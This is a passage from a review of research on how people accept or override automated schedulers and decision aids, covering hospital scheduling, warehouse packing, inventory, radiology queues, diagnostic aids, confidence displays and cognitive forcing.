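The resource nurse on a labour ward assigns each patient a nurse and a room. Patients arrive unpredictably and need different care as labour progresses, so she has to keep revising her plan, much as the MIT operators did with their vehicles. In *Robotic assistance in the coordination of patient care* (2018), Gombolay, Yang and colleagues gave nurses and doctors an automated scheduler for this job and recorded separately how often participants accepted good and poor recommendations. The first results, published in 2016, came from 17 people, and the 2018 paper extends the experiment to 24.

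### Advice on a simulated labour ward

The scheduler learned from more than 3,000 decisions that seven resource nurses made on a simulated ward. A program compared each assignment a nurse made with the alternatives, and learned to predict which of any two assignments a nurse would prefer. A good recommendation was the assignment that won the most comparisons. For poor recommendations, the experimenters reversed the ranking, so the scheduler might send a patient to an occupied room or give a new patient to a nurse who already had others to look after.

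The 24 participants worked through four ten-minute sessions, each covering four hours on the ward. The advice was good in two sessions and poor in two, and the experimenters did not say which. A small humanoid robot spoke the advice and gestured in half of the sessions, and the computer read it aloud in the other half. The text appeared on the screen in every session.

| | Robot | Computer |
|---|---|---|
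| Good recommendations accepted | 188 of 208 (90%) | 176 of 203 (87%) |
| Poor recommendations accepted | 26 of 204 (13%) | 21 of 214 (10%) |

Neither difference between robot and computer was statistically significant. A 2016 experiment by Robinette and colleagues had given reason to expect one, since everyone in a mock fire followed a robot, even along unsafe routes. The nurses and doctors found the robot more sociable than the computer but trusted the two about equally, at 4.22 and 4.16 out of 7. Trust depended far more on the quality of the advice, averaging 5.17 when the advice was good and 3.22 when it was poor.

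Each participant had two sessions with good advice followed by two with poor advice, or the reverse. Gombolay and colleagues found that errors rose significantly after the switch when the computer gave the advice but not when the robot did, and concluded that the robot may help people adjust. The counts support this only weakly, because people accepted poor recommendations at almost the same rate in the first session after a switch to poor advice: 9 of 51 from the computer and 7 of 49 from the robot.

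Adding the robot and computer sessions together shows something else.

| | First session | Second session | Third session, just after the switch | Fourth session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor recommendations accepted | 14 of 99 (14%) | 9 of 112 (8%) | 16 of 100 (16%) | 8 of 107 (7%) |
| Good recommendations rejected | 15 of 97 (15%) | 9 of 108 (8%) | 16 of 106 (15%) | 7 of 100 (7%) |

People made about as many errors in their first session, before any switch, as they did just after a switch. They seem to have needed about ten minutes to get used to each kind of advice. If trust left over from earlier sessions were the main cause of the errors, the third session should have been clearly worse than the first. Practice could have hidden some of that effect, though, since everyone knew the simulator better by the third session.

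These participants rejected poor plans much more reliably than Layton's airline pilots. But the poor route suggested to the pilots looked reasonable, while some of the poor advice on the ward was impossible to carry out. Participants responded to recommendations in only about two seconds, so they could probably judge many of them at a glance.

The high acceptance of good advice also doesn't show whether nurses would accept an unfamiliar plan that was better than their own. Gombolay and colleagues' scheduler imitated experienced nurses, so a nurse who accepted its recommendation may only have been agreeing with her colleagues. Gombolay and colleagues warn that acceptance does not prove that advice is good, and they measured no patient outcomes. The same cautions apply to *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2018), which reports nearly identical acceptance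 rates for labour nurses using this kind of scheduler.

### Packers who reach for a bigger box

Warehouse packers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba get instructions from an algorithm on which items to put in which box and in what order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages and that the departures increased packing time.

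Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deviation. In an information deviation, the packer has information that the algorithm lacks and finds a better solution, as could happen if the recorded size of an item were wrong. In a complexity deviation, the packer is unable or unwilling to carry out the instruction exactly. An algorithm that tries to fill every box as tightly as possible may produce a valid arrangement that takes several attempts to reproduce by hand. A packer with a queue of orders may take a larger box instead, without doubting the algorithm's calculations.

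The researchers then wrote a new algorithm that predicts which packages workers are likely to move to a larger box and adjusts the instructions for those packages in advance. They assigned orders at random to the new algorithm or the old one. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5 to 23.8 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent.

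Overrides became rarer because the instructions changed, which didn't require any change in the packers' trust. When the new algorithm calls for the larger box, a packer who would have chosen that box anyway now counts as following the algorithm. Larger boxes use more cardboard and space, so the new algorithm saves money only if the time saved is worth more than those added costs.

### Merchants who keep products on the shelf

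A company can judge an override by the packing time it saves. It can also compare profits with and without the override, as a US chain of car-parts shops did. The chain was deciding what to stock, which is inventory planning. This is closely related to scheduling but does not involve assigning tasks in time. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, studied merchants who could overrule a tool that flagged underperforming products for removal. The merchants rejected more than half of its recommendations.

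In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the chain followed the merchants' overrides in some shops and ignored them in others chosen at random. Profits were 5.77 per cent lower where the chain followed the overrides. But for products new to the market, overrides increased profits by more than 23 per cent, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

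The tool has no sales history for forecasting demand for new products, but merchants can ask the manufacturers. While a car is under warranty, its owner goes to a dealer for repairs, and the dealer buys parts from the manufacturer, so suppliers see early which parts are selling. The researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers often exchange this information. This makes the explanation credible, although the experiment did not vary what merchants knew.

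If new products account for a tenth of the chain's profits, overrides must have reduced profits on the other products by about 9 per cent. On the same assumption, the chain would earn about 2.3 per cent more by following overrides only for new products than by always following the tool. In Lee and See's terms, these merchants needed greater specificity, and a message that raised their general trust in the tool would not have provided it.

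Merchants at another spare-parts chain adjusted the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate what to stock. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports that these changes raised profits by an average of 4.92 per cent compared with automation alone. It may be better to let people correct an algorithm's inputs than its final decision, because they can add what they know without redoing the calculation. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not settle this. But the operators in OPS-USERS also improved on the scheduler's results partly by adding search tasks for it to plan.

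*Managerial Insight and "Optimal" Algorithms* proposes a method based on the same division of labour. A manager estimates demand as a single number, and the method uses a record of past forecasts to convert that number into a range of possible values with probabilities. An algorithm can then use these probabilities to calculate how much to order, which managers find hard to do themselves.

### Staff rosters and radiologists' queues

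In *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions*, Kwon, Raman and Tamayo (2022) studied an AI tool that forecasts demand in shops and schedules staff to meet it. In *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, Kwon (2024) says this work examines how managers can increase labour productivity by overriding the tool.

Another chapter of Kwon's thesis suggests that managers might take attendance into account. Irregular hours may help a shop match its staff to demand, but they can make employees late or absent more often. If a scheduling tool leaves this out, a manager who gives someone regular hours may get better attendance even though the tool rates the roster lower.

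Managers can also override a roster for reasons that do not help the company. Amazon warehouse managers repeatedly overrode a staffing algorithm, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider. Many thought conditions in the warehouse changed too much for the algorithm to make useful recommendations. They objected especially when it seemed to leave their own area too short of people to stay productive. A manager who keeps extra staff may improve the figures for one area while leaving another short.

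Radiologists often depart from the order of their queues. Ibanez, Clark and Staats (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, analysed 2.4 million readings and found that doctors tended to group similar cases and to choose those they expected to finish quickly. Cases had reached the queues at random, which helped the researchers separate the effect of reordering from differences between doctors and their cases. Reordering reduced productivity, especially when doctors did the shortest cases first.

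Doctors worked faster when similar cases happened to arrive together, but more slowly when they grouped the cases themselves. Ibanez and colleagues conclude that the time and effort of choosing outweighed the benefit of repetition. For example, if reading four similar scans in a row saves 30 seconds but finding them takes 40, the doctor loses ten seconds overall.

Doctors reordered more as they gained experience, and reordering hurt their performance less. Experience also affected how much people gained from AI guidance in a randomised experiment with nearly 6,000 shoppers for the grocery service Instacart. INFORMS's *AI Helps Workers Most When Paired With Experience, New Study Finds* (2026) reports that the guidance raised productivity and service quality on average. The experiment compared workers with and without guidance, so it does not show whether those who overrode the guidance were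 right to do so.

A study of remote radiologists suggests that pay can lead workers to disregard priorities. Hospitals marked each scan's urgency, and the radiologists chose scans from a shared pool. Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads* reports that less urgent scans were finished significantly sooner when they paid more for the work involved. The data covered more than 2.1 million scans from 62 hospitals and 115 radiologists, according to Medical Xpress (2023). People, not an algorithm, set these priorities, but radiologists could also choose better-paid scans over urgent ones in a computer-made queue, even when they agree with its priorities.

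### Overriding a scheduler one trusts

An override can therefore reflect missing information, a different goal or an instruction that is hard to carry out. Even someone who thinks the scheduler's plan is probably the better one can have good reason to change it. Let *q* be the probability that her own plan is better, *G* the time it saves if it is, *L* the time it loses if it is not, and *c* the time needed to make the change. Overriding saves time on average when:

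*q* > (*L* + *c*)/(*G* + *L*)

Suppose her plan would save ten minutes if it is better than the scheduler's and lose five if it is worse, and the change takes one minute. She should override the scheduler whenever *q*, the probability that her plan is better, is above 40 per cent. If she puts *q* at 45 per cent, she expects the scheduler to be right more often than not, but overruling it still saves 45 seconds on average.

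Accepting a poor plan can be just as sensible. If one plan in 20 has an error that wastes 20 minutes, checking every plan saves at most one minute per plan on average. A supervisor who needs two minutes to check a plan should therefore accept them all unchecked. She will then accept every bad plan, even if she knows how often they occur. People also accept plans because they would have made the same choice, or because their employer discourages changes.

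Workers who accept more recommendations can also perform better. In a field experiment at a fashion company, employees decided how many products to send to each shop using one of two algorithms that performed about equally well. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* reports that when employees felt very uncertain, those using the algorithm they could not interpret accepted more recommendations and performed better than those using the interpretable one. A researcher who saw only the acceptance rates might have concluded that these employees trusted an opaque system too much.

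### What researchers would need to record

A company normally sees only the result of the plan it carries out. Bail decisions have the same problem, since nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have offended if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a statistical method for such cases in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random ones.

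The car-parts chain obtained the missing results by ignoring overrides in some shops. Comparing those shops with the others shows whether overriding helped, but not why workers did it.

| Possible reason for an override | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The worker has information the algorithm lacks | Results get worse when the company ignores the override, and the algorithm proposes a similar change once it has the information |
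| The worker has another goal | Overrides change when pay or targets change, although the scheduler stays the same |
| The plan is hard to carry out | Easier instructions reduce overrides without changing the worker's trust |
| The worker under-trusts the scheduler | The worker underestimates how often its plans succeed, and overrides less after learning the true figure |

Several reasons can apply to the same person, as they probably did to the car-parts merchants, so researchers would have to compare kinds of cases as well as averages. They would also have to choose the right outcome to measure, because the experiment on forecast changes found that a more accurate forecast need not bring higher profits. A worker whose forecasts are less accurate could still be improving the result.

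Researchers studying why workers accept plans could sometimes ask for a worker's own plan before showing her the scheduler's, which would help distinguish relying on the scheduler from agreeing with it. They could also record how long she spends checking the plan and ask how likely she thinks it is to fail. A worker is over-trusting the scheduler if she greatly underestimates that risk and skips checks that would be worth the time, but not if she estimates the risk correctly and has no time to check.

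A hospital cannot ignore a nurse's objections at random when a patient could be harmed. It could randomly choose between the nurse's plan and the scheduler's when a senior colleague considers both safe, or replay the day's decisions on a simulated ward. The first method would exclude the most dangerous disagreements, and the second would miss anything the nurse knew about her patients that the simulation left out.

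## 2006 to 2026: correcting trust through practice and during the task

An introductory message is only one way to correct operators' trust. Trainers can let people practise with an aid that sometimes fails. Designers can display the aid's confidence in each recommendation, prompt anyone who seems to rely on it wrongly, or make people think before they accept its advice. An introduction mainly affects initial trust, but *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* argues that people must also recalibrate when a system's performance fluctuates or other information contradicts it.

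### Practice with an aid that fails

In Berlin, Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues ran a series of experiments in which engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and gave a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but each reading appeared only when they clicked on it and disappeared after ten seconds. They also had to log a value every minute and respond to a symbol that appeared at random, so checking competed with other work.

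In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some students encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the aid could fail. Those who had encountered failures later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, though not always completely. Students who followed a wrong diagnosis in the test tended to check less than those who did not. More checking should therefore prevent some of these errors, but the training had a clear effect only on checking.

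The same year, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, tested training that included missed alarms. The researchers told all 23 students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For about half of the students, the aid also failed to report two of the ten faults during an hour of training. The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

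| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Because everyone received the same warning, this comes close to comparing an introductory message with practice. Most students who received only the warning were unprepared for the first missed alarm, and the gap between the groups is probably too wide to be due to chance, even with groups this small. Skitka's students kept missing unannounced events after training that explained such errors, so seeing a failure may work where an explanation does not. The practice group's advantage was gone by the second missed alarm, apparently because the other group had learned the same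 lesson from the first. Practice is therefore most valuable where the first failure could be disastrous.

The practice did not make students less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Students who trained with wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses better but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. Muir and Moray had found that distrust spreads between functions of the same component, but the Berlin students doubted only the function they had seen fail. In Lee and See's terms, their trust had high specificity. This is desirable, but it means that trainers have to stage every kind of failure they want people to catch.

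### How long one failure is remembered

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested whether the lesson lasts by giving 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the end of their session. Half of them had also received one at the start. In between, the aid gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
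|---|---|---|
| 5 (half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

If the early failure had no effect, chance alone would still produce a gap this wide in the totals about 5 per cent of the time. Nearly all of the gap comes from the half-hour sessions. After two hours the groups differed by one student, so the experiment does not show that a single failure prevents errors for that long.

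The effect on checking lasted longer. Over the two hours, students who had seen the aid fail early on looked at 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92.0 per cent for the others, and they did not take significantly more time. Their trust ratings fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses, so a researcher who had only the ratings would have concluded that the effect of the failure was wearing off.

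People can check a reading without noticing what it shows. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading that contradicted it, and four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". Practice with failures can teach people to open the right displays, but they may still do so without thinking about the values.

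This kind of training takes time. The students in the 2010 experiment spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, then had to pass a 45-minute test before they worked with the aid. The extra checking also takes time, which is worthwhile in a spacecraft but perhaps not in a warehouse where the aid is rarely wrong.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. The Berlin results do not contradict this, because the practice helped by letting trainees experience the aid's failures. Hours of practice with an aid that always works give trainees no reason to check it.

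### Showing how confident the aid is

Practice prepares people for kinds of failure, but they cannot learn from it which particular recommendation will be wrong. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes an experiment with pilots who lacked that information. Twenty-seven pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with ice forming on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that described the icing problem, and nine had a display that gave commands for responding to it. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had received commands.

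McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether an icing aid would do less harm if pilots could see its confidence level. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated measure of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

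The comparison group, which had the kind of general information an introduction can provide, did worse. This is good evidence for case-by-case information because the study tested experienced pilots and measured stalls rather than opinions. The display also suited urgent work, since pilots used it while flying an approach.

### Better calibration without better results

Early experiments with machine learning produced a less encouraging result. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then decided whether to use the AI's. The researchers told some of them how many times out of ten the AI was correct about similar people, and had checked that these figures were accurate.

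Without the message, participants switched to the AI's prediction about equally often whether the AI was confident or not. With the message, they switched more often when the AI's confidence was above 80 per cent and apparently less often when it was below 60 per cent. The effect held even when they had to decide whether to delegate without seeing the AI's prediction, as a busy operator might have to. Participants' trust was therefore better calibrated, but their final predictions were no more accurate.

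Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants and the AI found the same people hard to judge. On average, participants were right 65 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent. Participants were less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence, so their own judgement was no better even when it was unsure. They usually agreed with the AI anyway when it was confident, so the message could change few answers.

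Suppose an AI is confident in half its cases and unsure in the other half. The next table compares two people who are each right 65 per cent of the time overall but have different strengths.

| | Same weaknesses as the AI | Different weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| AI right when confident | 95% | 95% |
| AI right when unsure | 55% | 55% |
| Person right when the AI is confident | 80% | 55% |
| Person right when the AI is unsure | 50% | 75% |
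| Result of always accepting the AI's answer | 75% | 75% |
| Result of accepting it only when the AI is confident | 72.5% | 85% |

Even if both people read the display perfectly and act on it in the same way, the first loses 2.5 points compared with blind acceptance, and the second gains ten. Low confidence is a reason to check an answer, but a reason to overrule it only if the person's own answer is more likely to be right.

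Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the AI by hiding marital status from it. This made little difference, perhaps because the AI's accuracy on test data fell only from 84 to 83 per cent. McGuirl and Sarter's pilots may have benefited more because they had independent evidence when the aid's advice was wrong, as they could see that the aircraft was not responding as it should.

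### Explanations and predictable errors

Designers can also try to make an aid more transparent by explaining its recommendations or how it works. Zhang and colleagues replaced the confidence message with a bar chart showing how far each attribute, such as age or occupation, had pushed the AI's prediction up or down. People who saw the chart were no better at telling sound predictions from doubtful ones, but only nine people took part, too few to rule out a moderate benefit.

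Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Lai and Tan, in which explanations improved people's accuracy. The AI in that experiment was right 87 per cent of the time and people on their own 51 per cent, so almost anything that made people accept more of its answers would have helped. The explanations made people accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, because they raised trust in general, as praise in an introduction does.

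A newer test also found no gain from explanations. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer and finally an explanation. They knew that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time. Seeing its answer raised their accuracy substantially, but only to 49.8 per cent. After the explanation they were more confident but no more accurate, at 48.8 per cent. The published statistics imply only about 27 participants, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

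If the AI was as accurate on these questions as it had been before, people lost far more by rejecting its correct answers than by accepting its wrong ones. People who were more confident in their own answer were less likely to switch to the AI's when the two differed. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching by about 42 per cent, so someone who would otherwise switch half the time would switch 37 per cent of the time. Lee and Moray had found the same effect of self-confidence in the milk plant. Explaining the AI's answer does not correct people's overconfidence in their own answers.

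Explanations also take time to read. In *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, Lehman (2019) varied how much information participants received about automation for military surveillance. More information did not change their trust, or how often or how quickly they handed tasks to the automation. Lehman suggests that they may have been too busy to use the extra information. Participants also preferred to keep control even when the automation was highly reliable and they were running out of time, and more information would not necessarily change that preference.

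Operators need less explanation of an aid when its errors follow a pattern. In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) had 30 people use several automated aiming aids to defend cities from falling missiles. Some aids always missed in the same direction, such as above and to the right of the target, while others missed at random. The researchers made both types equally accurate when working alone, with the better versions hitting about 70 per cent of targets and the worse versions 30 per cent.

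People performed better with the predictable aids, relied on and trusted them more, and had a lower workload. Someone who has learned that an aid aims too high can correct its aim without stopping to judge each shot, which presumably helped in the hardest rounds, when a new missile appeared every second. The higher trust ratings were justified here because people could perform better with the predictable aid, even though it was no more accurate. Designers cannot always make errors this regular, but they can avoid changes that make an aid's behaviour harder to anticipate.

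### Prompts when reliance looks wrong

A confidence display stays visible whether or not the operator needs it. Okamura and Yamada, in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment* (2020), proposed detecting poorly calibrated trust from a person's behaviour and correcting it when it occurs. They point out that most research had concentrated on keeping systems continuously transparent, and little had addressed how to detect poor calibration.

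A rule for doing this needs two estimates: *p*, the aid's chance of doing the present job correctly, and *h*, the operator's chance of doing it correctly by hand. The operator's choices then reveal the error:

- over-trust, if he keeps leaving the job to the aid while *p* < *h*
- under-trust, if he keeps doing it himself while *p* > *h*

For example, a drone's camera may detect road damage 90 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent in fog, while its operator detects it 80 per cent of the time in both. The operator should use the automation in clear weather and take over in fog. If he leaves it on when fog comes down, a message or sound can prompt him to reconsider.

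One wrong choice may be a slip, so the rule should require several. Suppose a prompt appears when an operator has made the worse choice in at least three of the last five decisions. Someone who over-trusts the aid and leaves it on in fog four times out of five will trigger the prompt in 94 per cent of such sets of five decisions. A well-calibrated operator who slips once in ten decisions will trigger it in less than 1 per cent. However, this rule delays the prompt by several decisions. In the MIT simulator, where a new plan came up every 30 to 45 seconds in some experiments, five decisions would take between two and a half and almost four minutes.

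The prompt adds little workload because it stays off most of the time, but the rule depends on good estimates of *p* and *h*. If the software overestimates *p* in fog, it will prompt a careful operator to rely on an aid he was right to switch off. It must also estimate *h*, which differs between people and may fall as they tire. Daronnat and colleagues found they could estimate people's trust ratings from their performance, their reliance and the difficulty of the task. A designer could use such a model to track trust without interrupting operators, but would still need *p* and *h* to know whether the trust was misplaced.

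The MIT operators could not switch the scheduler off, so a prompt for them would have to be based on another measure, such as how often they intervened. In Clare's model, the best range was 3.5 to 5.5 interventions every two minutes. A low count could mean that an operator trusts the scheduler too much or that the scheduler's current plan needs no correction, so the software would also have to check the state of the search.

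### Making people think before they accept

Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt quick judgements and make themselves consider alternatives. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied this idea, known as cognitive forcing, to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They suspected that people seldom study an AI's explanation and take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

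Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others had to click a button, make their own choice or wait 30 seconds before seeing the suggestion. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

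| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Click, decide first or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think first reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people who had no AI still did much better on the meals that the AI got wrong. Thinking first raised accuracy on those meals by 19 points. On meals the AI got right, the averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72 per cent when people saw its suggestion at once to about 67 per cent when they had to think first. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out and overall accuracy hardly changed.

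Making people doubt the AI in general, as an unfavourable introduction might, would probably have done worse. If it had lowered acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same number of percentage points, people would have lost more correct answers than they gained, because most of the AI's answers were right. Forcing people to think would be worthwhile if wrong answers did more harm, as they might for a patient with diabetes. But a designer who counts only the reduction in over-reliance will overestimate the benefit.

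People gave a higher complexity rating to the systems that made them think (2.95 out of 5) than to those that showed the suggestion at once (2.64). They also rated the systems that made them think slightly lower for trust and willingness to use them, but these differences were not statistically significant. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues therefore warn of a trade-off between how well a design works and how well people like it. A company that picks the design its staff rate most highly could end up with more over-reliance.

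The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, the forced steps raised the share of fully correct decisions, including the replacement, from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy hard thinking. Among the others, it rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the easier task of identifying the ingredient.

### What suits an operator in a hurry

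The MIT operators spent between 4.5 and 7.7 seconds on each new plan, depending on how well they performed. A 30-second wait would fill the whole interval between some plans, and a busy operator would probably spend it answering messages instead of thinking about the plan. A button takes only a click, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forced steps. Swaroop's experiments suggest that deciding first reduces over-reliance under time pressure but takes longer.

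| Method | Helps people tell good advice from bad | How long the effect lasts | Cost when time is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory message | Only if it describes when the aid fails | Until experience outweighs it | None during the task |
| Practice with failures | For the kinds of failure practised | At least two hours for checking, less certain for errors | Extra checks, after hours of training |
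| Confidence display | Yes, and it improves results if the person has something to add | While the display is on | A glance at each recommendation |
| Explanation | Little sign of it in these experiments | Unclear | Reading time |
| Predictable errors | Yes, once people have learned the pattern | Probably while the pattern holds | Very little |
| Prompt based on behaviour | Points out poor reliance, after a delay | Unclear once the prompts stop | An occasional interruption |
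| Forced thought | Partly, with some good advice lost | Unclear once the step is removed | From one click to 30 seconds or more |

These judgements come from different tasks and people, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The best reason to combine methods is that they act at different times. Practice can prepare operators for a kind of failure before an urgent mission, and a confidence display can show them when that failure is likely, so they don't have to check every recommendation.

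A single confidence figure would be of limited use for a scheduler, because a plan is rarely just right or wrong. The MIT scheduler's main weakness was that it left remote areas unsearched. A display could highlight the areas and tasks that the current plan leaves out, so that the operator would know which parts he can improve. Unlike Zhang's participants, the MIT operators were able to improve on the automation, since they beat the unaided scheduler in most missions.

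Such a display could still fail if operators were too busy to look at it, as Lehman's participants may have been. Designers should judge it by the area covered and the mistakes made, not by operators' opinions of it. At MIT, letting operators adjust the scheduler's objectives raised their confidence without detectably improving performance.
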